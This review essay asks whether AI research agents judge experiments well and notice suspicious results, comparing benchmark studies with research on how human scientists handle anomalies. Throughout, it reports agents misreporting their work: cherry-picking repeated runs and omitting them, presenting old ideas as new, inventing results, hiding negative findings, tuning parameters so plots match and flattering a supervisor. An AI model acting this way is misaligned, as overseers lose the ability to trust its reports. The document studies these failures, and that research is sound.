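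Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 produced a method that came close to SDPO. By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and the remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, but that result calls for some caution because Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

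The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Unable to find a real improvement, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. The best of ten training runs of the same method is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. Both models' reasoning shows they understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats at all. Both write-ups also presented familiar ideas as new.

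Jaffe and Sherburn saw the same weakness in Fable 5.1, but the consequences here were worse. These agents repeated runs to get a larger number, whereas a strong expert does it to find out how large an improvement must be to distinguish it from random variation. The agents apparently knew enough to make that check, so teaching them about random variation wouldn't be sufficient.

Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so for them the task was closer to remembering a method and making it work. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it didn't match the original. It also didn't acknowledge where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, got several negative results, and gave up.

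That decision is the clearest example of abandoning the wrong approach. Several failures are a reason to doubt an untested idea, but when a method has already worked in published research, they are better evidence of a mistake in the implementation. The materials scientists Woo and Walsh observed usually blamed themselves before a published technique, and that habit would have helped here.

### Why the results conflict

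Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.8 was used in two of the tests. Its compute multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), roughly level with the best experts, but it scored only 2 and 1 out of 6 in the shadow evaluations. TasteVal's separate Coder doesn't seem to matter either, because Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when Jaffe and Sherburn had it do everything itself.

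The tests differ in what they supply and in the human work they use for comparison.

| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluations | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | A score after each successful experiment, with little random variation | None, apart from AI reviews | Scores that vary noticeably between identical runs |
| Are known methods enough? | Yes | No | No |
| Human comparison | The best of a few experts with the same budget | The standard of a leading conference | A published method |

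The most natural explanation is that agents do well when someone else has decided what counts as progress. In TasteVal, a Researcher with a poor idea finds out soon after the experiment finishes, usually from a scoring run of under ten minutes. It doesn't need to know when to stop exploring or whether a dataset is convincing. Conditions were similar in Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, where Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The agents that investigated whether weak models can supervise strong ones also had a score to improve.

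Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the score on four tasks. The Researcher knew that a score existed, but not how it worked or what its value was. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models tried to build their own measure of progress in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden test contained, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those results often predicted the final score badly.

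With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could also see their scores, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without them. If the loss is real, it seems too small to explain the rejected papers. Halving Opus 5.5's multiplier would leave it at about 1.15, level with experts who could see their scores. But even with the score hidden, the Researchers had a fixed problem and didn't have to decide what would make a convincing paper.

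InnovationEval shows that agents need more than a metric to improve. Its agents could measure their results, but the results varied by chance, so the agents had to judge which improvements were real. They also needed an idea that went beyond known methods, which TasteVal didn't require of anyone. A better version of the explanation is therefore that agents do well when each experiment gives a quick, reliable result and a good combination of existing methods is enough.

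Some of the conflict could also come from how each study compared models with people. In TasteVal, people had the same few days and computing time as the models. The shadow papers took much longer and used far more processor time, and no one has given a researcher six days and $3,000 to answer the same questions. Many good researchers would probably also fail to write a publishable paper within those limits, but they might hand in half of a promising study rather than a complete, heavily qualified study of a dead end.

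### METR's results from November 2026

If the explanation is right, agents should keep improving quickly on tasks with a clear answer and lag on those that need judgment. Recent work by METR broadly fits this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, based on the time people need for it. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

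In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The task is similar to what the agents in the shadow evaluations had to do, because designing an evaluation requires deciding what would count as evidence. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That result is harder to blame on a poor scaffold or a badly managed budget, since judging an argument doesn't take six days of experiments.

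METR's other results from that month concern people working with models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The random assignment makes it unlikely that better researchers chose the better model. But the task had a clear measure of success and a person was steering, so the study supports only the half of the explanation that is already well established.

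According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from agents choosing experiments and how much from agents carrying out people's choices.

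Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a smaller benchmark, similarly reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges in which they had 12 hours to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

Researchers often attribute this pattern to how companies train models. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, the standard account is that reinforcement learning favours tasks on which good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. Some people add that research taste is especially hard to train because it can take years to find out whether an idea mattered. That argument is stronger for choosing problems than for the decisions discussed here. A bigger test can often show within days whether the first one was large enough to justify dropping a hypothesis.

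### How much can three studies show?

The evidence against the agents comes from very few projects. Before the shadow evaluations, 12 of the study's co-authors estimated the agents' chance of earning at least a "weak accept", and the median was 30%. If that had been the true chance for each paper, both would have been rejected about half the time. Counting InnovationEval as a third failure adds little evidence, since it tests one technique in one narrow area of AI research. An agent that succeeded on 30% of such projects would still fail all three about a third of the time.

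The agents' logs are better evidence than the tally of failures. They show models from two companies, in different scaffolds, using small experiments to decide large questions and not revisiting those decisions. A team that expects poor judgment may find it more readily in a log, but some of the evidence needs little interpretation, such as a 42-hour plan that lasted five hours. TasteVal offers some independent support, because Jaffe and Sherburn saw a model neglect repeat runs even while it competed well with experts.

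The agents in the shadow evaluations were also weaker than today's best. Opus 5.5 is about 2.7 times as efficient as Opus 4.8 by TasteVal's measure, and a model that gets more from each experiment might find a good approach before it has to give up on a bad one. But judgment about when to give up may not have improved at the same rate. Fable 5.1 is much newer than Opus 4.5 and far outperforms it on TasteVal, yet it still dropped SDPO after a few bad results.

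## How do experienced researchers recognise a suspicious result?

When an experiment contradicts a prediction, either the prediction is wrong or the experiment went wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 apparently picked the wrong explanation when it dropped SDPO after a few bad results. Biologists face this choice all the time, and in the early 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded them making it.

### What happens at laboratory meetings

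In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year spent in four leading American laboratories. Before a weekly meeting, he asked the presenter what the latest data meant and what should happen next. He taped the meeting, then interviewed the presenter again to find out whether it had changed their thinking. He relied on the tapes because the scientists could not reliably report their own reasoning. In *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories* (1997), he reports that they had forgotten key steps within two days and were surprised by the transcripts.

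In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 meetings, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories. Of 417 results, 223 (53%) contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of these, suspecting, for example, a wrong incubation temperature, and first questioned the theory for the other 27. In interviews, they explained that experiments often go wrong, so an error was the best first guess.

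The scientists followed up 154 of the surprises with further experiments, and 84 of them happened again. For these 84, they now offered 51 explanations that changed the theory and only 33 that attributed the result to the method. A laboratory experiment with 32 participants found something similar. Participants who had read that a pill was unlikely to affect mood at first gave too little weight to data showing that it did, but after 40 cases the researchers could no longer detect this bias.

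Expected results received much less attention and typically led straight to the next experiment. In four meetings at the largest laboratory he studied, Dunbar counted 23 exchanges about 22 expected findings and 176 about 18 unexpected ones, or roughly one exchange per expected finding and ten per unexpected one. Concentrating on surprises is a sensible use of meeting time, but it can miss errors in expected results. Ghag's folded protein was exactly what Ghag hoped to see, so a group that questioned only surprises would have accepted it.

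Dunbar also writes that scientists in the largest laboratory made little attempt to explain surprises away. This seems to conflict with the 196 results blamed on the method, but the two analyses covered different laboratories, and Dunbar's count of surprises included effects in the predicted direction that were unexpectedly large. Someone may also test the method after blaming it, so the result isn't necessarily ignored. The scientists did ignore some surprises, mainly early in a project when the result contradicted only a working assumption nobody cared much about.

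### What colleagues' questions contribute

At one meeting, a postdoc drew 11 conclusions about HIV from five sets of findings. Colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or discarded seven of them.

Dunbar recorded another meeting that produced a discovery. A postdoc had expected one type of immune cell to go to the heart and another to the joints, but had found both types in both places. The laboratory's director asked why, and the postdoc didn't know. The director didn't know either, but then asked a more specific question that someone in the room could answer: what did the two types have in common that could let both into the heart? That reminded the postdoc of a colleague's experiments, which suggested a shared chemical feature. The group went on to propose that one mechanism lets a cell into an organ and another starts the disease there, whereas everyone had previously assumed a single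 mechanism.

Good questions can also come before the experiment. *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science* (Baker and Dunbar, 1996) transcribes a meeting at which a graduate student, called Ellen in the paper, was struggling with a technique for showing which cells in a tissue bind a molecular probe. The head of the laboratory asked about a positive control, a sample in which the probe should definitely bind. Ellen wanted to concentrate on the tissues first, but the head insisted on the control because without it a blank result could mean either that Ellen's hypothesis was wrong or that the technique had failed. Each attempt took five or six weeks, so an uninterpretable result would have wasted more than a month.

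Seniority is only part of what makes such questions useful. *How real science labs work* (2014) quotes an earlier paper in which Dunbar found that less experienced scientists were more willing to hold on to a hypothesis. He also found that groups whose members had similar backgrounds tended to respond to problems by changing temperatures and concentrations until something worked. People with different knowledge were better at suggesting comparisons with other systems. These findings come from a handful of successful laboratories, so they can't show that these habits caused the success. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn note that Dunbar concentrated on group meetings in molecular biology, which leaves open how scientists treat an odd result when alone at the bench.

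### How can anyone know that an instrument works?

Scientists normally test an instrument by checking that it gives the correct result. A thermometer, for instance, should read 100°C in boiling water at sea level. But if nobody has detected what an instrument is meant to measure, the only way to learn the correct result is to use an instrument that works. Harry Collins, who also studied the sapphire measurements, calls this circle the experimenter's regress. He argues that no formal criterion can break it, and that scientists end such disputes by a kind of negotiation in which their careers and interests play a part.

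The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin argues that scientists have good reasons for believing results, even without a formal rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, lists his strategies. One is calibration, such as checking a new spectrometer against the known spectrum of hydrogen. Another is to look for an artefact that should be present, such as the spectrum of the oil in which a chemist had to dissolve a sample. Scientists can also rule out alternative explanations, as they did with faulty transmission, lightning and dust before accepting that there were electric discharges in Saturn's rings.

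Franklin builds on two strategies from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The first is to use independent methods. If microscopes that work on different physical principles all show the same dots in a cell, the dots are unlikely to come from a flaw in the microscopes. The second is to intervene, for example by injecting a dye and checking that the cell changes colour. Sometimes the results themselves are the best evidence that they are real. A poor telescope might have shown Galileo false spots of light near Jupiter, but it is very unlikely that it would have made them move like moons.

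Collins's main example is Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and picked them up, but Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. When the critics applied Weber's method to their own data, they still found no gravitational waves. Collins objects that an artificial pulse might not resemble a real wave, so a method that misses the pulses might still detect real waves.

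That objection has some force against the calibration, but it doesn't explain away another problem with Weber's results. Weber reported coincidences, signals that appeared in two distant detectors at the same moment, between sets of data that had actually been recorded four hours apart. No wave could have caused them, whatever gravitational waves are like. So Franklin seems right about this case. Scientists can often escape the regress by finding a case where the correct answer doesn't depend on the disputed phenomenon.

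### Six checks, and an example

A mentor can combine these strategies into six checks, most of which take less than a day. Suppose a student is training a program to diagnose a disease from microscope slides. The student has slides from 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease, and divides the patients into five groups of 200. The student trains the program on four groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been the test group once. The program gets 194, 194, 195, 194 and 194 patients right, or 97.1% overall. An older program scored 60%.

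A result can be suspicious because of its size. The error rate has fallen from 40% to 2.9%, nearly fourteenfold. If other papers on the disease report cutting errors by a tenth or a fifth, this result is either a breakthrough or a mistake, and mistakes are far more common.

**Known limits.** The correct answers come from doctors' diagnoses, and two doctors who examine the same patient agree only 80% of the time. If each doctor is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are independent, then:

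(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80

This gives e ≈ 0.11. A program that always recognised the disease would therefore match a doctor's diagnosis only about 89% of the time. The student's program could beat that by learning the doctors' habitual mistakes, but a 97% match suggests it is using something other than the disease.

**Strength of the baseline.** The student ran the older program with its default settings. When it is tuned as much as the new program, it scores 74%, which reduces the improvement from 37 percentage points to 23. That is still too large to ignore.

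As a control, the student gives the program only the blank glass at the edge of each slide. The program should now be guessing and score within about three points of 50%. It scores 96%, because 97% of the ill patients had gone to one hospital and 97% of the healthy ones to another, and the two hospitals' scanners produce slightly different shades of white. Shuffling the diagnoses at random would have missed this. The score would have dropped to 50% as it should, because shuffling also breaks the link between hospital and diagnosis.

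A result can be suspicious because it varies too little. In groups of 200 patients, chance alone should make the number of correct answers vary by two or three. Five scores would fall within one patient of each other only about once in a hundred times. Here the student had given every group the same mix of hospitals and diagnoses, so a program that recognised only the hospital would get about 194 right every time.

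Experienced researchers ask who could have made the result come out this way. They consider everyone who made a choice before it appeared, including whoever collected a set of slides and divided them into groups. Usually nobody has cheated, although supervisors do sometimes miss fraud. They also ask how many analyses people tried. In the 1960s, particle physicists looked for new particles as bumps in graphs and accepted a bump of three standard deviations. A deviation that large had a 0.27% probability of arising by chance at any one point, so a thousand points would produce about 2.7 of them. Physicists therefore raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which reduces the expected number to about 0.06.

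The student could have found the fault even faster by looking at the program's mistakes. All 29 were among the 30 patients who had gone to the "wrong" hospital for their diagnosis.

### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy announced that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the 730 kilometres, so the neutrinos seemed faster by 25 parts in a million. The team had spent months looking for a mistake, and the effect was about six times the estimated uncertainty.

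Most physicists still expected a mistake, partly because of a known limit. In 1987, detectors on Earth had picked up neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away. If those neutrinos had been faster than light by the same proportion, they would have arrived this long before the light:

168,000 years × 0.000025 ≈ 4 years

The supernova's neutrinos arrived about three hours before its light, which fits the time the light needed to escape from the exploding star. They had much less energy than the neutrinos from CERN, so the comparison wasn't conclusive. But the physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon calculated that neutrinos travelling as fast as OPERA had reported should lose much of their energy on the way, and the ones reaching Italy had not.

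Repeating the measurement didn't reveal the fault, because both measurements used the same timing system. That autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses, which made it clearer when each neutrino had set out, and 20 neutrinos again arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out uncertainty about their departure times as the explanation. The team eventually found a badly connected fibre-optic cable that had delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, and a clock fault that partly cancelled the delay. In March 2012 ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, found that the neutrinos arrived when light would have.

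Dunbar's biologists usually began to take a surprising result seriously when it recurred, but agreement between runs was not enough at OPERA or in the sapphire case.

### Remembering a paper that didn't exist yet

In August 2026, AI safety researchers published a test of whether language models can plan experiments. They hid most of the experiments in four recent papers and asked seven models to propose the missing ones. A model trained on one of the papers could reproduce the answer from memory, so the researchers also asked each model whether it recognised the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently recognised a paper on alignment pretraining.

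A reader pointed out that this was impossible. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before the paper, and Sonnet 4.6's training data stopped in May 2025. It was also odd that Haiku remembered something the much newer Claude Fable 5 did not. The reader didn't think the models had memorised any of the papers, so the mistake didn't directly undermine the main findings, but it made the rest of the work harder to trust.

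One of the researchers admitted reporting the wrong cutoff dates and suggested that the two models' apparent recognition of the paper was a hallucination. The researcher then ran a new check, asking each model four times to name a paper's authors from its title. No model named any of the six authors of the alignment pretraining paper, but three models named four of the five authors of another paper. The researcher attributed this to a well-known earlier paper by much the same team, and concluded that the original check was poor.

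The reader replied that the new check still didn't measure what matters, which is how much of a paper's content a model remembers. The reader proposed asking the model for details of the paper and comparing its answers with those of a model too old to have seen it. The older model is a control that should fail. The original test had included such a control by accident, because Haiku could not have read the paper. Its "yes" therefore showed that a model's claim to recognise a text was unreliable.

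### When suspicion misleads

Suspicion can lead researchers to dismiss surprises that are real. In the meetings that Fugelsang and colleagues analysed, the scientists questioned the theory for 27 surprises at first, but for 51 once surprises had recurred, so they must have changed their minds about at least 24 results they had first blamed on the method. Nobody knows how many of the 69 surprises they never followed up were also real.

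Researchers can also be less suspicious of results they hope to see. Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors when they got 1, the value their theory predicted. The true value is about 2. A mentor can guard against this by choosing the checks before seeing the result and applying them whether or not the result is welcome.

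Checking a result against known limits can fail when the limit is wrong. In April 1982, the materials scientist Dan Shechtman was examining a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese with an electron microscope. The alloy produced a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry, which was impossible for a crystal according to the textbooks. Colleagues assumed he was looking at twins, ordinary crystals that had grown together at angles and could produce a misleading pattern, and his group leader asked him to leave the team.

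Twinning was a reasonable suspicion, and Shechtman could test it. If the pattern came from several crystals, a small enough region should contain only one of them and show an ordinary pattern. He examined smaller and smaller regions, and the tenfold symmetry remained. The textbook rule turned out to apply only to crystals whose structure repeats at regular intervals, which scientists had assumed was true of all crystals. The limit that OPERA's critics relied on was safer, because it rested partly on measurements of neutrinos.

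Shechtman didn't manage to publish the result until November 1984. Many crystallographers didn't accept it until about 1987, when other groups grew crystals large enough to study with X-rays, the method they trusted most. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, kept defending the twinning explanation until his death in 1994. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011, two weeks after OPERA announced its neutrino result.

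## Do AI agents notice suspicious results, and do they act on them?

An agent can mishandle a suspicious result by failing to notice it, by noticing it and doing nothing, or by hiding it. The finished report may look much the same in each case, so telling them apart usually takes the agent's log, the record of everything it wrote and ran. An agent has failed to notice a problem if it never mentions it in the log. It has noticed without acting if it admits the problem in its report but ignores it in its conclusion. It has hidden the problem if the problem appears in the log but not in the report, as when GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeated training runs out of its write-up. These definitions cover only what an agent wrote, because nobody can reliably establish what it intended.

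The three failures require different things from a supervisor. To spot what an agent missed, the supervisor has to know the field. If the agent has already written the problem down, the supervisor only has to read the whole report and insist on a correction. Hidden problems take the most work to find, because someone has to compare the report with the code and data.

### Eight hundred research runs

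In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents the same 100 research tasks, a collection they call AutoResearchEval, and looked for failures in all 800 runs. The tasks came from published papers in seven fields, including biology, geophysics and materials science. In 70 of them, the agent was told what the field had believed and what remained unexplained, but not how the original researchers had answered the question. In the other 30, the agent had to improve a score.

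Six of the agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, with models that included Claude Opus 4.8. The other two were GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. Runs had a four-hour limit and averaged 92 steps. On the open-ended tasks, the agent had to plan, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results and write a report. It then had to reread the report as a sceptical reviewer and append a review.

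Experts read complete runs and drew up a list of 45 failure patterns. A judge built on Claude Opus 5 then looked for these patterns in every run. It could open the code, data and logs and repeat calculations that needed little compute, so it could catch reports of work that the code never did.

On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge agreed with them on 92.1% of the decisions about whether a pattern was present. That sounds better than it is. Most patterns were absent from most of these runs, so two judges ticking boxes at random, at the same rates, would have agreed about two thirds of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

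κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript. The experts reached 0.85 with one another after five rounds of refining the definitions.

| What the judge recorded | Runs (of 800) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a severe flaw in its own work and delivered it uncorrected | 660 | 82.5% |
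| Exaggerated its findings while concealing negative results | 625 | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method didn't support | 620 | 77.5% |
| Validated a result circularly or relied on a shortcut | 552 | 69.0% |
| Missed a fatal flaw in its final check | 502 | 62.8% |
| Accepted outputs without question | 315 | 39.4% |
| Invented results | 125 | 15.6% |

One run can appear in several rows. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of all the failures the judge recorded.

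Circular validation means testing a claim in a way that assumes the answer. In one run, the agent had to learn from noisy observations how a simplified model of the atmosphere behaves. Instead, it typed in the equations that had generated the data, and its forecasts had an error of exactly zero, compared with 0.21 for the best published method. The zero should have been a warning, but the agent described the procedure in its notes as ordinary practice.

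In one run, an agent using MiniMax-M3 failed to notice that its result was suspicious. It simulated a battery and calculated that one kind of wear would have to destroy 122% of the electrode material before anyone could detect it. A published study had already detected this wear, so the agent should have suspected its own code, which did contain a tenfold error in units. Instead, it presented the contradiction as a critical finding.

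The most common failure, though, was noticing a problem without fixing it. Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the habit of checking a result, revising it if it fails the check, and asking whether the whole approach was sound. The agents often checked their results but stopped there. The judge found a superficial self-review in only 18 of Opus 4.8's 100 runs, compared with 54 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, so Opus 4.8 apparently looked harder for flaws. But it delivered work with severe flaws uncorrected in 84 runs, and Gemini did so in 60. An agent that finds more flaws but fixes few of them will do worse on this measure than one that hardly looks for them.

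### From a failed model to a headline

In one run, the agent had to find out whether a small, interpretable model could beat a deep neural network at forecasting the energy used by heating and cooling systems. It began well by downloading real data, splitting it into training and test sets in time order, and taking care to keep information from the test period out of training. It then trained an LSTM, a type of neural network, as the baseline, and two simpler models called GAMs.

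The network learned almost nothing. Its R², a measure of how much of the variation in the data its forecasts explain, was 0.076. Always predicting the average would score about 0, and the agent noted that networks like this typically score above 0.6. A careful researcher would have stopped to find out why the training had failed.

The agent compared the models anyway, and the smaller GAM beat the network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was correct, but the result showed only that the network was broken.

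In its review, the agent correctly wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that the headline finding was "uninterpretable". It also called for a comparison with the simplest possible forecast, which repeats the last observed value and takes one line of code. But it didn't add that line or retrain the network. The abstract still opened with the 22.4%, so anyone who read only the abstract would see a claim the agent had already rejected.

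### What pushes the rates up

The instructions probably account for some of the uncorrected flaws. The agent had to append a review naming the weakest point in its argument and the evidence that would change the verdict, but it didn't have to revise the report afterwards. An agent could therefore follow the instructions exactly and still count as having ignored a flaw. A good student would have fixed the abstract without being asked, but failing to do so is less serious than disobeying an instruction.

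The judge was also under pressure to find problems, because an automated check normally rejected any analysis that didn't list at least 28, including at least three in the agent's review of its own work. After a rejection, the next attempt had to list at least five more. Only six of the 45 patterns concern self-review, and two of those almost never occurred, so nearly every run had at least three problems assigned to the remaining four.

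The judge's agreement with experts may not hold for the whole collection either. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that in the validation sample the judge found about 10 patterns per run and the experts about 11. Across all 800 runs, the judge found an average of 16, so it may have been stricter there than in the sample. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in verdicts about an agent's reasoning, which include the uncorrected flaws, than in verdicts based on a file.

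The 78.1% figure for concealed negative results needs care because the category also covers exaggeration. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement in a program for detecting objects in images. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15, on a scale where a usable program scores well above 0.5. The agent admitted that both scores were low but called the comparison robust. The headline was misleading, but the agent hadn't hidden the numbers. Some of the 625 reports did hide something, but the number that did is unknown.

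There are clear cases of hiding. In one, a DeepSeek model reported a check in which it had catalogued 30 statements in one historical text and 14 in another, but its code contained no such catalogue. A model that graded the report without looking at the code gave it full marks. The rate of invented results varied far more between models than the rates of other failures did, from 3 in 100 runs for Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-max.

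These objections mean the true rates are probably lower, but they don't account for runs like the energy forecast, where the agent's own words contradict its abstract.

### A baseline that couldn't support any conclusion

A broken baseline also ruined one of four attempts in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) to produce machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as choosing ideas, planning, and evaluating results, while Claude Code wrote the programs and the text. Two other attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

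The attempt with the broken baseline concerned world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. World models usually learn by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The agents proposed training one to reconstruct the features that a separate vision model extracts from each image, and comparing it with Dreamer, an established method. Claude Code rewrote Dreamer in a different software framework and mistakenly fed it zeros instead of the real rewards, so the part of the program that should learn which situations are good had nothing to learn from.

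The rewritten Dreamer performed 95% below the established figure. The system still tested the hypothesis and announced success because the new method matched the baseline.

No outcome of the comparison could have supported a conclusion about the new method. Suppose Dreamer normally scores 100 and the broken version scores 5. If the new method scores 10, it has doubled the baseline's score but is still far worse than a working Dreamer. If it also scores 5, both programs may be failing because neither receives any rewards. If it scores 2, the idea may be bad, or the fault may do more damage to the new method.

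A result is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, which means that this ratio must be greater than 1:

P(result | hypothesis true) / P(result | hypothesis false)

Two programs that never receive a reward will do about equally badly whether or not the idea is good. The ratio for a tie is therefore close to 1, and the result shouldn't change anyone's mind. As with OPERA's neutrinos, repeating the experiment wouldn't help. A line of code in the new method also kept the new training signal from reaching the model, so the experiment never tested the idea.

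The system eventually caught this when a separate evaluation agent rated the implementation's fidelity as low, declared the comparison invalid and called for a complete reimplementation. But this kind of evaluation was not dependable. Trehan and Chopra found that it tended to miss failures when it relied on reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs, and in the project that succeeded, a person had to point out degenerate output.

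An agent in that project also responded well to a negative result. The agents had tried to detect attempts to trick a language model into giving harmful answers by checking whether the model's replies to the same prompt differed in meaning. When the method failed, the revision agent proposed investigating why, and that investigation became the paper, which reports that the method missed 85% to 98% of the attacks. People still had to tone down the draft's optimism. The study covers four ideas and uses models from 2025, and Trehan and Chopra didn't count the failures systematically, so it can't show how common any of this is.

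### Two weeks of supervising Claude

In an account that Anthropic published in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes what it took to catch such errors in a real calculation. The calculation involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. The usual approximations break down at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step.

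Schwartz chose the problem and kept the final judgment of what was right. He delegated the rest to Claude Opus 4.5, which did the calculations, ran the simulations, drew the figures and wrote the paper. He gave it only written instructions and never edited a file or pasted in a calculation of his own, though he allowed himself to pass on work by GPT and Gemini. After three days, Claude had a 20-page draft, and the plots soon matched his expectations.

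When Schwartz then read the work properly, a term containing ln(3) looked wrong. As he kept questioning Claude, he found that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree. He had also asked for a band showing three sources of uncertainty, but Claude dropped one that it judged too large, then smoothed the curve. The resulting plot looked as one would hope, and Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

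The most serious error was in the formula that the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't spot the mistake right away. After he had spent hours confirming what was wrong, he got Claude to derive the missing piece by writing it two sentences.

Standard checks in the field, such as whether the result agrees with simpler calculations where it should, revealed more errors. Claude didn't know which checks to run, but once Schwartz named one, Claude finished it in about five minutes. A student who didn't know how to do the check might have taken two weeks. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work. The models caught some of one another's errors, but in a few places all three missed terms that Schwartz then found.

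Claude failed to notice a problem when it copied the wrong formula. It hid a source of uncertainty, whatever the reason, when it dropped that source from a plot that was supposed to include it. Claude's admissions are harder to interpret. It once told Schwartz that it had been "just masking the problem", but he also found that under pressure it would eventually give whatever answer he seemed to want. An admission made after an accusation is therefore weak evidence that the model had noticed the problem earlier.

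The project took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student. By his estimate, which covers a single paper, he worked roughly six to eleven times as fast as he would have alone.

An astrophysicist replied in Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026) that "the supervision is the physics". Schwartz knew what the answer should look like and which checks to demand because he had spent decades doing similar calculations the slow way. A beginner with the same tools would have produced a wrong paper without realizing it. The astrophysicist argued that better models will let a supervised agent tackle more problems but will still need someone who understands the physics.

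The point about beginners is convincing, and Schwartz agrees that his expertise was essential. The slogan understates Claude's ability, since Claude did derive the correct formula once it knew what was missing. The prediction about better models is less convincing, because one project with one model can't show that later models will never run the standard checks unprompted.

Agents still struggle with whole physics projects. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark from November, has 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. The best of 26 configurations of 22 models passed 46 of its 168 runs (27%). A manual review of the logs attributed the best agents' failures mainly to a lack of rigor in their reasoning and limited expert intuition, rather than to gaps in their knowledge of physics.

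### A simulator with missing physics

A few recent models can cope with at least one kind of hidden fault. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure how well a heated plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores, and how quickly it loses heat to the air. An agent received data from one experiment, could design up to four more, and could fit a simulator of the plate to the results. For each property, it had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

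In many of the tasks, the simulator left out something that affected the real plate, and nobody told the agent. The plate might contain a glued joint, lose heat through its sides, or conduct heat differently as it warmed up. In about 30% of the tasks nothing was wrong, so an agent couldn't succeed by distrusting everything.

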